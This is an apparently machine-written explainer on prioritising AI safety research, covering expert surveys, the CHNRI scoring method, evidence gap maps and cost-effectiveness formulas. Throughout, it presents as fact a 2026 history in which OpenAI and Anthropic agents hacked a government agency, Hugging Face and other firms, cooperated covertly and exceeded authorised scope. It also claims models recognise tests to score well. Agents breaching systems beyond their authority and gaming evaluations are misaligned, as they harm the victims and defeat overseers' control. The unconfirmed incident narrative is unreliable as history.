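# Setting AI safety research priorities under time pressure and uncertain evidence

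## What it means to rank research before the harm can be observed

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse the systems, the systems malfunction, or their operators lose control of them. The field has more questions than it has money and staff to study. A funder might have ten proposals that all sound sensible and money for only three. One team wants to test whether a chatbot's refusals hold up in languages other than English. Another hopes to detect deception from a model's internal computations, and a third would study how companies could check one another's safety promises. The funder has no record of which earlier projects prevented harm, and for the worst harms no such record could exist, because those harms have not happened.

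The field's early agendas listed research problems without ranking them. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter with a research priorities document that grouped questions under headings such as verification, security and control. A year later, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Systematic attempts to rank research, such as an expert survey of 105 research areas, came much later.

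Each of the ten proposals is a *research option*, meaning a question, project or whole research area considered alongside others for effort or money. Many options begin as an *evidence gap*, a question on which existing research is absent, thin or unreliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a synthesis that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, lists such gaps by topic. One is how well safeguards work in practice for small and medium-sized firms. This gap is not yet a priority, because the funder does not know what an answer would cost, who would act on it, or how much harm depends on it.

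To rank the gaps, the funder needs at least one *criterion*, a stated basis for judging options, such as how much harm a success would avoid. Because there are no outcomes to measure yet, people who know the work have to supply the scores. Structured procedures for obtaining and combining their judgements are called *expert elicitation*.

The three grants form a *portfolio*, the set of options funded together and judged as a whole. A portfolio need not consist of the three highest-scoring projects. Suppose the top three all monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Bengio and colleagues note that models trained to produce benign-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. One change in training practice could therefore undermine all three projects, while a lower-scoring project based on a different assumption would be unaffected. After paying out the grants, the funder will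 want some sign of progress. A *proxy outcome* is something observable now that stands in for the harm reduction nobody can observe, such as a developer's adoption of a method or a score on a safety test.

### Ranking risks and ranking research

Funders need to consider what research could change as well as how severe each danger is. Some AI developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these "open-weight" models after release. However dangerous a released model is, research has to aim elsewhere, for example at filtering the training data of the next model. A smaller worry is that a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English will comply in Swahili. Bengio and colleagues give this worry some basis, citing studies in which chatbots misbehaved more often when the training data held little text in the user's language. A team could probably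 test one product in days, and the developer would then know whether it had something to fix.

Some invented numbers show how far the two orderings can diverge. Let risk A carry an expected harm of 1,000 units and risk B an expected harm of 100. A project on A has a 0.5% chance of a result that cuts the harm by a tenth. A project on B, at the same cost, has a 40% chance of a result that cuts the harm by a fifth. The expected harm avoided is then

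- for A: 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.5 units
- for B: 100 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 8 units

So the project addressing the smaller risk is better by a factor of sixteen. But the order flips if A's chance of success is above 8%. Two experts who put that chance at 10% and 0.5% will therefore rank the projects in opposite orders, and there is no track record to show whose estimate is closer.

People also disagree about which harms belong on the list. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* contrasts "safetyists", who worry mainly about catastrophe, with an AI ethics camp that wants to focus on harms already under way, such as biased systems and mass surveillance. Some in that camp see talk of future superintelligence as a distraction from these harms. Better estimates of what research can achieve would not settle this disagreement, so the funder has to decide which harms count, and state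 the decision, before anyone starts scoring.

### From a finding to less harm

Research reduces harm only after several steps. Someone has to establish a finding, someone has to turn it into a method that works outside the laboratory, and developers, governments or users have to adopt that method. If all goes well, there is then less harm than there would otherwise have been.

In work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, evidence becomes scarcer at later stages. Findings are plentiful, with one crowd-sourcing initiative gathering more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers also have usable methods, such as adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Laboratory tests can measure the result. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks has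 been falling but remains relatively high.

Adoption is harder to observe. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and there are few outside checks on compliance. Some researchers have built tools that help people judge a model's answers to complex tasks, but outsiders do not know how much developers use these tools in training their most advanced models. For the last link, the fall in harm, Bengio and colleagues find a lack of evidence on how far the emerging risks can be mitigated in real-world conditions. A good method can still fail because nobody uses it, which is consistent with the view in *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

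The weak links dominate any estimate. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of a finding, and a finding has a 50% chance of yielding a usable method. If the chance of adoption could be anything from 5% to 50%, the chance that the project gets as far as adoption lies between 1.5% and 15%. More careful work on the first two numbers would barely narrow that tenfold range. The funder might learn more from asking a developer's safety team whether it would use the method than from commissioning another review of the science. (The calculation does leave out side benefits. A failed project can still train people or close off a dead end.)

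Proxy outcomes stand in for harm that can't yet be observed, and they should be treated with some suspicion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test the company built after its agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This is decent evidence that Astra avoids a failure OpenAI already knew about. But OpenAI made both the model and the test, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so Astra's perfect score may partly reflect recognition of the test.

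Scores can also depend heavily on how the test is set up. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of capability rather than safety, Astra scored 99.9% with special supporting software and 62.7% with the neutral version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Medicine has the same chain but much better feedback on the final outcome. Health agencies estimate deaths and disability by disease, so a funder can see how large a problem is before paying for research and whether it shrinks afterwards. Randomised trials compare treated patients with similar untreated patients to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. They can also show that a proxy is misleading. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats predicted sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular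 beats the drugs did suppress, and found that more than twice as many died on two of the drugs as on placebo.

Research on catastrophic AI risks can't be judged by whether deaths fall or by comparison with a control group. Fraud, fake intimate imagery and cyberattacks are closer to the medical case because they already occur and leave traces, although systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. This difference can bias a ranking, because a funder who rewards strong evidence will tend to favour harms that already leave records, whether or not they matter most.

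### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when a technology changes faster than evidence about its effects accumulates. If they act early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the technology may cause harm first.

A research funder can reasonably act on thinner evidence than a legislator, because a poor grant wastes money and some researchers' time, while a poor law can stay in force for years. Research also produces much of the evidence, so less of it will arrive if funders wait for it too. But if funders act early, scarce researchers may spend two years on a method for systems that developers have since replaced.

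The 2026 edition is an example of the lag. It appeared in February, drew on evidence published before December 2025, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. At a panel on 20 February, the edition's chair, Yoshua Bengio, nevertheless singled out AI agents as deserving much more attention, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026). Agents work on a task for hours or days with credentials and internet access, so they have less human oversight than a chatbot.

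In September a UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs published its first thematic report, on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts open-source AI software. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) quotes him as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The incident did not meet the February definition of loss of control. Still, a funder who waited for this kind of evidence before supporting work on containing agents would have started about seven months after Bengio's earlier remark.

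### Pace and incidents in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) reported that the time horizon in its original data doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a figure of about one human work week for recent models, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Agents also reached real systems without authorisation. In June, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government agency, the first known case of its kind according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. An attack on Hugging Face followed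 in July. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that by August, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic were known to have hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. In September, Anthropic's chief executive and other heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and OpenAI later abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

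Forecasters disagree widely about how soon extreme AI risks could arrive. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency, argued in lectures in November that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a material risk within six to twelve months. He acknowledged that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases supports any specific estimate of this risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes both men and adds that most people in the AI safety community still think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

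Much of the recent alarm comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

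Sceptics point to what the benchmarks leave out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks there than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of task models could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts imply.

The time-horizon measure has problems too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more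 and relied on estimates for the rest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations this autumn, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The sceptics seem right that benchmarks overstate what models can do in open-ended work. But this does not refute the alarmed forecasts, which depend on how much AI can speed up AI research, because computers can check the results of much of that research.

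The dispute matters more for some of the funder's ten proposals than for others. A six-month test of ways to contain agents is useful on either view. A five-year programme of theory is worth little if Kokotajlo is right about 2027, but possibly a great deal if progress is as uneven as Naam believes. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat less than even odds, and rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail without a fallback if events take longer. That is a reason not to stake all three grants on one date, and models of deadlines offer a way to decide how to divide them.

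## Defining the decision and listing the options

A list of research options depends on five choices made beforehand: who decides, how much money or labour they have, over what period they will spend it, which harms count, and how large a single option is. Suppose a private foundation has $10 million to spend over two years on technical research that could prevent severe harm from AI agents, and treats one team's two-year project as an option. Its list might include new ways to monitor agents, tests of the environments meant to contain them, and studies of how groups of agents behave. The table varies the five choices one at a time.

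| Choice | New answer | Effect on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | A developer's own safety team | Studies of the company's private usage logs come in |
| Money | $100,000 | Small tests stay, such as whether one monitoring tool works in a second language; the studies of groups drop out |
| Period | Six months | Tests with existing tools stay; new monitoring methods drop out |
| Harms | Discrimination counts too | Audits of agents that screen tenants or job applicants come in |
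| Size | One doctoral thesis | "Monitor agents" becomes a dozen narrower questions |

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) built several of these choices into its questions to 53 experts about 105 technical areas. It asked whether solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Eight areas scored high on the first question and low on the second, among them confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes over several years, so the low scores are not a reason for a funder with more money and time to leave them out.

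Who is deciding matters as much as the budget. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents an agenda that the security company Irregular wrote with the research organisation RAND and others. The agenda's most important priorities tend to need governments or large partnerships, while its most cost-effective ones are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. A foundation that copied the most important priorities would fill its list with work it can't do alone.

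Definitions of harm differ by orders of magnitude. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, gives as examples of catastrophe more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. An accident that killed 5,000 people would meet O'Brien and colleagues' threshold but fall far short of MIT's example of a million deaths. O'Brien and colleagues would count a collapse of privacy only if it also caused enough deaths or financial damage.

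The intended readers sometimes influence which problems a list includes. Hendrycks and three co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, many of whom he thought would be unreceptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He later helped write a version about that risk, which covered many of the same areas and a few more. It still included only problems that could be studied through machine learning experiments, so it is incomplete as a general list of safety problems.

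### Three ways to build the list

The easiest way to start a list of options is from an existing survey of the literature. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a graduate thesis. O'Brien and colleagues drew their initial list mainly from this survey and refined it with about 15 experts. Their list therefore reflects the survey's selection criteria, which favoured problems that were not speculative, were ready for research and bore on current or forthcoming models. O'Brien and colleagues then removed governance and social questions, which fill much of the last of the survey's three parts.

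The list also influenced who was on the panel, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had first-authored the papers cited as examples of each area. An area with no literature would have been missing from the list, and probably no one on the panel would have noticed.

An open call to experts can bring in unpublished ideas. The CHNRI method in global health begins this way, and so do many of the question lists that coalitions compile. The organisers then have to sort out duplicates, vague submissions and proposals that differ a hundredfold in cost. People also tend to propose what they already work on, so a call that circulates mostly among interpretability researchers will bring in many interpretability proposals.

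The other approach starts from a threat model, a description of how a particular harm could come about, and works backwards. Take the harm to be another attack like the one on Hugging Face. For that to happen,

1. an agent has to go beyond its task,
2. it has to find a way out of its environment,
3. its operators have to miss this or notice late, and
4. they have to fail to stop it before it does damage.

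For each step of the attack, the funder asks what would block it and what nobody yet knows about that block. At the second step, one such question is which common containment set-ups still let an agent reach the internet. At the third, one is how long after an agent's first unauthorised action an alarm is raised. Some steps need no research. If cutting network access would be enough and operators don't do it, the problem is getting them to do it.

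One page of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual overview of the field, comes close to this approach by matching research agendas to a list of core problems. It counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address AI systems' reasons to resist shutdown or modification. The difference is worth investigating, but an agenda can be anything from a single, focused research programme to a huge area with no leader, so the six agendas could involve more work than the 24.

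A threat model can't produce questions about a danger that nobody has described. A funder with one harm in mind should probably still start with a threat model, then search the literature for existing answers. A funder with a broad remit would need dozens of threat models, so starting with the literature is more realistic.

### Evidence gap maps

Development agencies look for missing research more systematically, using evidence gap maps, which are grids that show which questions have been studied. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) has made them since 2010. ENN's *An evidence gap map* summarises one from 2021 on food systems in low- and middle-income countries, where the evidence on nutrition and food security was plentiful but disorganised.

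The mapmakers first draw the grid. Its rows are interventions and its columns are outcomes (3ie, *How to use evidence gap maps*, 2024). In a map about food, one row might be adding iron to flour, and the columns might include anaemia and child growth.

They then search research databases using written search terms and inclusion rules. The 3ie maps include impact evaluations, which estimate what a programme changed, and systematic reviews, which bring together the studies on one question. Next they code each study into the map's cells, so a flour trial that measured both anaemia and growth goes into two. Coders also rate their confidence in each systematic review, typically as high, medium or low. This rating concerns the review's methods, not the size of the effect, so a low-confidence review can report a large benefit.

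Each occupied cell in the finished map has a bubble labeled with its number of studies. A cell with fifteen trials and no trustworthy review needs a review, which costs far less than a sixteenth trial. *Understanding Evidence Gap Maps*, a guide from the Inter-American Development Bank, interprets empty cells as pointing to "clear priorities for future research".

A cell in an evidence map can be empty for different reasons. In a map of food research, the cell for the effect of iodised salt on crop yields would be empty because nobody expects an effect. Another cell might be empty because no study could fill it. When a government ends a food subsidy for everyone in the country on the same day, no similar households there still receive it and could serve as a comparison. Or researchers may have overlooked the question.

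In AI, likewise, nobody can test whether a containment method holds against a system far more capable than any that exists. But if nobody has tested whether a monitor still works when an agent reasons in Swahili, a team could probably do so in weeks. Before paying to fill a cell, a funder can call a few specialists, for much less than a mistaken grant would cost, and ask how the intervention could affect the outcome, what study would detect the effect, and who has already tried.

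Even a map cell full of papers may not help much. *Evidence and Gap Maps* (2021) notes that maps direct users to papers, and many decision-makers have no time to read them, especially when a cell holds ten or twelve.

In an evidence gap map for AI safety, the interventions (rows) are easier to list than the outcomes (columns). *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks, although it did not search systematically or assess whether the measures work. Outcomes are harder to list because the harms of most concern have not happened. *Towards evidence gap maps for AI safety*, a forum post, includes a mock-up with invented ratings of how 13 interventions, such as taxes and treaties, affect data, algorithms and computing power. A commenter replied that gap maps work once a field agrees on its outcomes, and was unsure what those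 would be for AI safety. They still saw a use for a map that only recorded whether anyone had done something yet.

### Counts of AI safety research

Several teams have made something like that simpler map by counting papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), the latest count, covers 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. One language model screened the titles and abstracts for safety and ethics, and a second model checked the candidates and assigned topics. This left 2,182 safety papers. The table gives the largest topics and some of the smallest.

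| Topic | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 422 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 398 |
| Monitoring | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 |
| Control (limiting the damage an uncooperative model can do) | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

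These numbers go out of date quickly. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, so well over half of the total comes from that last year. The classification is also rough in places. When a different model reclassified papers by whether safety was a main aim, its labels matched the original ones 85% of the time, but the agreement was only moderate after Silva corrected for chance.

A larger problem for a funder is that Silva left out preprints, workshops, journals and industry reports, as well as the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one would expect many evaluations to appear. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which also covers preprints and online forums, lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on autonomy and 6 on weapons of mass destruction in the year to November 2025. Silva found 11 on dangerous capabilities in six years. The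 categories don't match exactly, and a paper can appear under more than one heading. Even so, Silva's count looks like a poor guide to how neglected these evaluations are.

The broader search also has gaps. The review's *Methodology* says that the team used only public information and mostly captured work "you can write a paper on already", and that the absence of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance.

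Work inside companies is the hardest to see. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from a research database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. But the count excludes system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep findings internal. The companies may therefore have done more of this work than the count shows. A foundation that wants to fund work on monitoring agents should ask the developers' safety teams what they have already tried, even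 if they can answer only in general terms.

Relevant research may also be published under a heading other than safety, so a funder who searched only for safety papers could pay for the same finding twice. None of the 2,182 papers that Silva classified as safety names Black communities. But papers on filters for toxic language, and one on alignment training, found that these safety measures harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Silva classified those papers as ethics. This division results partly from Silva's definitions, as the paper acknowledges, but the abstracts themselves almost never describe racial harm in terms of safety.

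Broader definitions of AI safety change which work counts as part of the field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences and counted robustness and explainability as safety, whereas Silva put most such work in a separate class. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the terms that occur together in peer-reviewed papers and finds a cluster on safe reinforcement learning, which mostly concerns agents that must respect constraints in uncertain surroundings. Silva's 19 safety topics do not list it separately.

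### When one area becomes three

Splitting an area into several entries on the list can change how much money it receives. Suppose the foundation lists four areas and divides its $10 million equally, so each gets $2.5 million. Someone then replaces "monitoring agents" with three entries: monitoring their reasoning, monitoring their actions and monitoring their messages to one another. Each of the six entries now gets about $1.67 million, so monitoring gets $5 million in total, three times as much as any other area, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

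Real lists are uneven in this way. Anwar and colleagues use eleven subheadings for tools for interpreting models and five for the safety of multi-agent systems. They never proposed equal funding, but a funder who gave every subheading the same grant would spend more than twice as much on interpretation as on multi-agent safety.

Rankings also depend on how finely the options are divided. Six of O'Brien and colleagues' ten highest-ranked areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with separate entries for cyberattacks, deception, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If these evaluations had been listed as a single area, they could have taken only one of the ten places. Splitting an area can also hurt it, because it leaves fewer raters for each part, and O'Brien and colleagues excluded areas with two or fewer ratings on either question from their ranking.

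One remedy is a common size rule, such as "work that three researchers could finish in two years". The thesis-sized questions in Anwar and colleagues' paper follow such a rule. O'Brien and colleagues instead attached the same $10 million figure to every area, which makes the answers easier to compare but leaves the areas unequal in size.

Organisers can also merge two entries when one result would answer both, or when the same team would do both with the same tools. They should do this before anyone scores the list, because afterwards everybody can see who gains from a merger.

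The foundation could instead set budgets by group. Monitoring would then get $2.5 million whether it had one entry or three. This protects the other areas, but someone still has to define the groups. Silva's taxonomy divides safety into seven groups. The largest has 779 papers and the smallest, technical governance, has 28. Equal budgets for those two would give technical governance about 28 times as much money per existing paper. That could be a sensible response to neglect, but the foundation would need a reason for it other than how the list is grouped.

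## Choosing criteria and combining scores

Once the foundation has its list, it has to decide what makes one option better than another and how to combine many people's judgements into a single ranking. Health researchers have far more practice at this than AI safety researchers do. One of their main procedures is the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which developed it between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank funding. More than 200 published studies have used it, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* (Rudan, Ozoh and colleagues, 2026).

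### The CHNRI method in order

The organisers first define the context. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) lists five standard elements of context: the population, the disease burden, the geographic limits, the time scale and the funder's attitude to risk.

These choices can determine much of the result before scoring begins. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* (Rudan, El Arifeen and colleagues, 2011) describes an exercise that the World Health Organization coordinated to support a UN goal of cutting child deaths by two-thirds by 2015. The experts therefore looked for effects within five to ten years. Of the 30 lowest-ranked questions, 20 were about entirely new interventions, which ranked low mainly because the experts saw little chance that they would reduce pneumonia in time. If the foundation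 asks for results within two years, it should expect theoretical work on AI to score badly for the same reason.

The five standard criteria roughly follow the path from a study to less disease, with equity added at the end. The right-hand column gives the scores, out of 100, for the top-ranked pneumonia question, which was about what keeps sick children from getting care.

| Criterion | What the experts judge | Top question |
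| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerability | Could a well-designed, ethical study answer it? | 89 |
| Effectiveness | Would the resulting intervention work? | 93 |
| Deliverability | Could health services deliver, afford and sustain it? | 88 |
| Burden reduction | How much could it reduce deaths? | 57 |
| Equity | Would disadvantaged groups benefit? | 92 |

The organisers then invite experts to propose research questions, and merge the overlapping ones. For pneumonia, 45 experts sent in more than 500 ideas, which became 158 questions. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a later paper in the same series, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed the first 50 applications and found that slightly over half of about 10,000 submitted ideas were duplicates. But organisers can merge too much. The nine oxygen questions on the pneumonia list ranked anywhere from 11th to 144th,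 and a single entry called "oxygen research" would have hidden this spread.

Each expert then scores the list alone, without discussing it with the others. Every criterion breaks down into smaller questions, fifteen in all in the usual version. *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa* begins with whether the research question is well framed, with well-defined end points. A yes counts 1, a no counts 0 and an undecided answer counts 0.5. Experts who feel uninformed leave a blank. The score on a criterion is

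criterion score = (yes answers + 0.5 × undecided answers) ÷ (yes + no + undecided answers)

Blank answers are left out of both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose ten experts judge whether a method for monitoring AI agents would work, and six say yes (1 point each), one says no (0), one is undecided (0.5) and two leave a blank. The score is 6.5 ÷ 8, or 81%. If the organisers counted the blanks as noes, the score would fall to 65% only because some of the panel didn't know the subject. *Global research priorities related to the World Health Organization Labour Care Guide* uses a harsher version, in which agreement earns 3 points, disagreement 1, and "not well informed" 0, so an expert who abstains lowers an option's score more than one who opposes it.

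Leaving out the blanks can also inflate a narrow area's score, because the experts who feel informed about it often work in it and may be the most optimistic about it.

### Weights and agreement

So far all five criteria count equally. The method also lets stakeholders, such as patients, health workers and members of the public, say which criteria matter more. They rank the five from 1 (most important) to 5. If they valued all five alike, each would have an average rank of 3, so the organisers set

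weight = 3 ÷ average rank

Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, give the example of an average rank of 2.47, which yields a weight of 1.21. The weighted priority score is then

priority score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)

where each s is a criterion score and each w its weight. Some teams divide by five instead, which makes no difference when the weights average 1. In Salam, Ameen and colleagues (2023), in *Research prioritisation on prevention and management of preterm birth*, for example, the weights run from 0.90 to 1.08 and add up to 5.

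The pneumonia exercise weighted its criteria less evenly, giving burden reduction 1.75 and each of the others between 0.86 and 0.96. These weights came from an internet survey of people interested in priority setting. The plain average of the top question's five scores is 83.8. Weighting burden reduction at 1.75 and the rest at 0.9 lowers it to 79.5, close to the published 79.7, because burden reduction then counts for about a third of the total and even the best questions scored only 57 on it.

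The published list of the top sixteen questions gives all the criterion scores, so anyone can check how much the weights mattered by redoing the ranking with equal weights. The first five questions stay in the same order, but at least two drop out of the top ten, including a study of which pathogens cause childhood pneumonia. The question in sixteenth place, on what affects the use of WHO's strategy for managing respiratory infections, moves up to joint ninth among the sixteen. Yoshida and colleagues report even less movement in two other exercises. Weighting left the same 20 options at the top in a South African exercise on child health and the same 15 in an Indian one on diseases that spread from animals. The choice of weights may therefore matter little to a funder with money for three projects, but it could decide the last few grants if there is money for ten.

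The last step measures agreement. For each of the fifteen smaller questions, the organisers take the share of scorers who gave the most common answer, then average the fifteen shares. In the pneumonia exercise, this average expert agreement ranged from 46.7% to 76.3% and was lowest for entirely new interventions and for contested topics such as air pollution. The measure does not correct for chance. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Mortality and Morbidity of Childhood Diarrhoeal Disease* rejects kappa, a statistic that tries to correct for it, because with many scorers and few possible answers, even full agreement could be due to chance.

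High-ranked questions usually show high agreement. Majumdar, Keats and colleagues (2025) found a clear trend like this among 56 questions about Afghanistan in *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health*. The trend is partly arithmetic, since a score of 90% is possible only if at least 80% of the informed experts said yes, so the agreement is not separate evidence that the experts are right. Agreement is more useful in the middle of the scale, where a score of 50% can mean that everyone is undecided or that half the panel says yes and half says no. The difference matters to an AI safety funder because a split panel may be worth bringing together to find out what the two sides know.

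### What organisers change

In the first 50 applications of the procedure, only a third of the teams kept the five standard criteria. Some used only three, and one used thirteen. The most common additions were feasibility, acceptability, low cost and sustainability, each in 22% of the exercises. About three-quarters of the teams looked ten years ahead, and a similar share did not involve outside stakeholders. Rudan and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength and encourage it.

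Choosing the criteria also gives the organisers a lot of influence. If a list has both "deliverability" and "feasibility", most experts will probably score the two similarly, and practical projects will be credited twice. Organisers who add a criterion that overlaps with an existing one effectively raise the existing one's weight without consulting stakeholders.

Some criteria don't fit every kind of research. For example, a survey of how often AI agents exceed their instructions produces no intervention, so it can't be scored on deliverability. *Global research priorities on COVID-19 for maternal, newborn, child and adolescent health* handles this by scoring descriptive questions on only three of its six criteria.

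### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

None of the five standard CHNRI criteria asks directly what the research would cost or how much of it others already fund. A framework from effective altruism, a movement that tries to compare ways of doing good, has both. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* comes from a nonprofit that gives career advice, and multiplies three factors. Pablo (2022) attributes this version to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed it in late 2014, and writes the factors as ratios:

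- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar, which is the number a funder wants.

In a hypothetical example, escapes by AI agents have an invented expected harm of 1,000 units, so solving 1% of the problem avoids 10 units. If doubling the resources would solve 2% of the problem, each 1% increase solves 0.02%. Other funders will spend $20 million on it over the next two years, so an extra $1 million is a 5% increase and avoids 10 × 0.02 × 5 = 1 unit of harm. If the others were going to spend only $2 million, the same $1 million would be a 50% increase and avoid 10 units.

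The ratios work only for small additions. If the foundation put its whole $10 million into the $2 million area, funding would rise by 500%, which would solve 10% of the problem according to the calculation. But if each doubling solves 2%, then six times the funding is about 2.6 doublings and solves roughly 5%. For an area with no funding, the percentage increase is undefined.

People often count neglectedness twice. In the example, an extra $1 million solves 0.1% of the problem in the $20 million area and 1% in the $2 million area, which makes the smaller area ten times better. A rater asked about tractability may well give these figures, because it is natural to think of tractability as how much our money would achieve. But the figures already reflect how little others spend, so multiplying them by neglectedness makes the smaller area look a hundred times better.

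Something like this seems to have happened in the guide to AI safety areas that Hendrycks and a co-author wrote, which rates each area with one to three dots per factor. The guide gives "power-averseness", which means training models not to gain more power than they need, three dots for neglectedness because only a handful of people work on it. It gives the area two dots for tractability, partly because there are many easy problems, which it attributes to almost nobody having worked on the area.

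The rater can avoid this by defining tractability strictly as the effect of a doubling, as 80,000 Hours did when it replaced an earlier qualitative scale. Alternatively, the funder can drop neglectedness as a separate factor and ask directly what share of the problem an extra $1 million would solve, with existing spending as one consideration. The second method is probably easier for a funder who already has specific proposals with budgets. It also avoids assuming that every area has diminishing returns. Some projects need a minimum size before they achieve anything, and for them a lack of other funders is a disadvantage. *Against neglectedness* argues more broadly that the three-factor framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

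### Adding and multiplying ratings

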